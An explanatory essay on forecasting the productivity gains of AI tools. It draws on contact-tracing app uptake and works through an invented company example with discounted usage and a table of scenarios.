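A forecast should include a range and a probability so that readers can decide how much risk to accept. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a railway example in which a budget has a 50% chance of being enough if planners add 40% to the first estimate, and a 90% chance if they add 68%. Ranges from the app record are much less reliable because they come from a handful of countries. An AI forecast would need an even wider range, extending both above and below the central estimate.

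People dismissed apps that still prevented infections because of reports that the apps needed 60% uptake to work. Those reports led them to treat one scenario as a minimum requirement. People could make the same mistake with claims about AI writing 90% of code or doing 100% of research tasks. Narayanan expects no sudden change as Anthropic's measure of automated work approaches 100%, because people will still do the parts that are hard to specify.

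Some thresholds are real. An epidemic shrinks once R falls below 1, and AI research might speed up sharply once AI can do nearly all of it. Even AI Futures Project, which expects this speedup, describes the growth as continuous, though very steep. Forecasters who expect it and those who don't can both state what they predict when 50%, 80% and 95% of AI research is automated, and readers can start checking those predictions long before automation reaches 95%.

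### A worked forecast

Suppose a company with 1,000 office workers wants to know how much working time a new AI assistant will free. The figures here are invented. The company expects 90% of staff to have access, 80% of those to use the assistant regularly, and regular users to spend 60% of their hours on tasks it can help with. It expects the assistant to save 25% of the time spent on those tasks, after accounting for the time staff spend checking and correcting its output, and assumes that staff put all the saved time to good use.

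hours gained = access × regular use × suitable tasks × net time saved × share put to use

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.25 × 1.00 = 10.8%

If everyone works 40 hours a week, that is 4,320 hours a week across the company.

The 80% figure for regular use came from a staff survey, so the company discounts it. The NHS app had 57% as many active users as the British survey had predicted. Multiplying regular use by 0.57 lowers it to 45.6% and the gain to 6.2%. If staff put only half the saved time to use, the gain is 3.1%, or about 1,230 hours a week.

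The discount applies only once, because a worker can benefit from the assistant even if her colleagues ignore it. For an app that needs two users, the company would have had to multiply by 0.57 twice, which leaves about a third of the original effect.

Even a single discount of 0.57 may be too large. Some of the NHS app's shortfall came from people whose phones could not run it, about 26% of adults in one British survey, and the company has already allowed for staff without access. Among people with suitable phones, uptake was roughly 39%, compared with 29% overall. If most respondents to the original survey had such phones, the ratio for willingness alone is about 0.77. The gain is then 8.3%, or 4.2% if half the time is put to use.

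However, 0.57 is near the top of the range for the apps, which runs from 0.06 to 0.60. If staff still put half the saved time to use, the full range gives a gain of 0.3% to 3.2%. American workers estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, so the company's original 10.8% should have looked high from the start.

Use is also only one of the five inputs, and correcting it does not fix a wrong assumption about whether the tool helps. If the assistant slowed people down by 19%, as AI did in METR's first trial, the company would lose 4.7% of its hours at the discounted level of use, and more if staff used it more.

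### When the tool improves or comes with the job

Now suppose the assistant gets much better over two years. It can help with 80% of a regular user's hours instead of 60%, and it saves 40% of the time spent on that work instead of 25%. Staff who had ignored it see what their colleagues can do with it, and regular use reaches the 80% that the survey predicted. The table compares this case with the earlier forecasts and with one where the company builds the assistant into software that everyone must use.

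| Case | Access | Regular use | Suitable tasks | Time saved | Put to use | Hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 90% | 80% | 60% | 25% | 100% | 10.8% |
| Use discounted | 90% | 45.6% | 60% | 25% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Use discounted, half the time put to use | 90% | 45.6% | 60% | 25% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Improved tool | 90% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 11.5% |
| Required software | 100% | 100% | 60% | 25% | 50% | 7.5% |
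| Required software, reluctant users | 100% | 100% | 60% | 15% | 50% | 4.5% |

With the improved tool, the cautious forecast of 3.1% is too low by a factor of almost four. The discount on use explains only part of the error, because the better tool would have raised the gain to 6.6% even if regular use had stayed at 45.6%. A company that expects its tool to improve should therefore date each input and revise all of them, perhaps every six months, instead of keeping the same discount.

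When an employer requires the software, the survey answers no longer predict use, so the 0.57 correction does not apply. The remaining uncertainty is in the other inputs. Workers who would not have chosen the assistant may have less need for it, or may ignore its suggestions and do the task as before, so the last row assumes a smaller time saving. Login records would show 100% use in either case. England had a similar problem in 2021, when people installed the NHS app to check in at pubs and millions of them had contact tracing switched off.

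The formula does not work at all for an agent that does work nobody at the company would otherwise do, such as checking every old contract for errors overnight. The agent saves no working hours, because nobody was spending any on the task. The company would instead have to forecast how many errors the agent will flag, how many of those are real, and how many somebody will correct.
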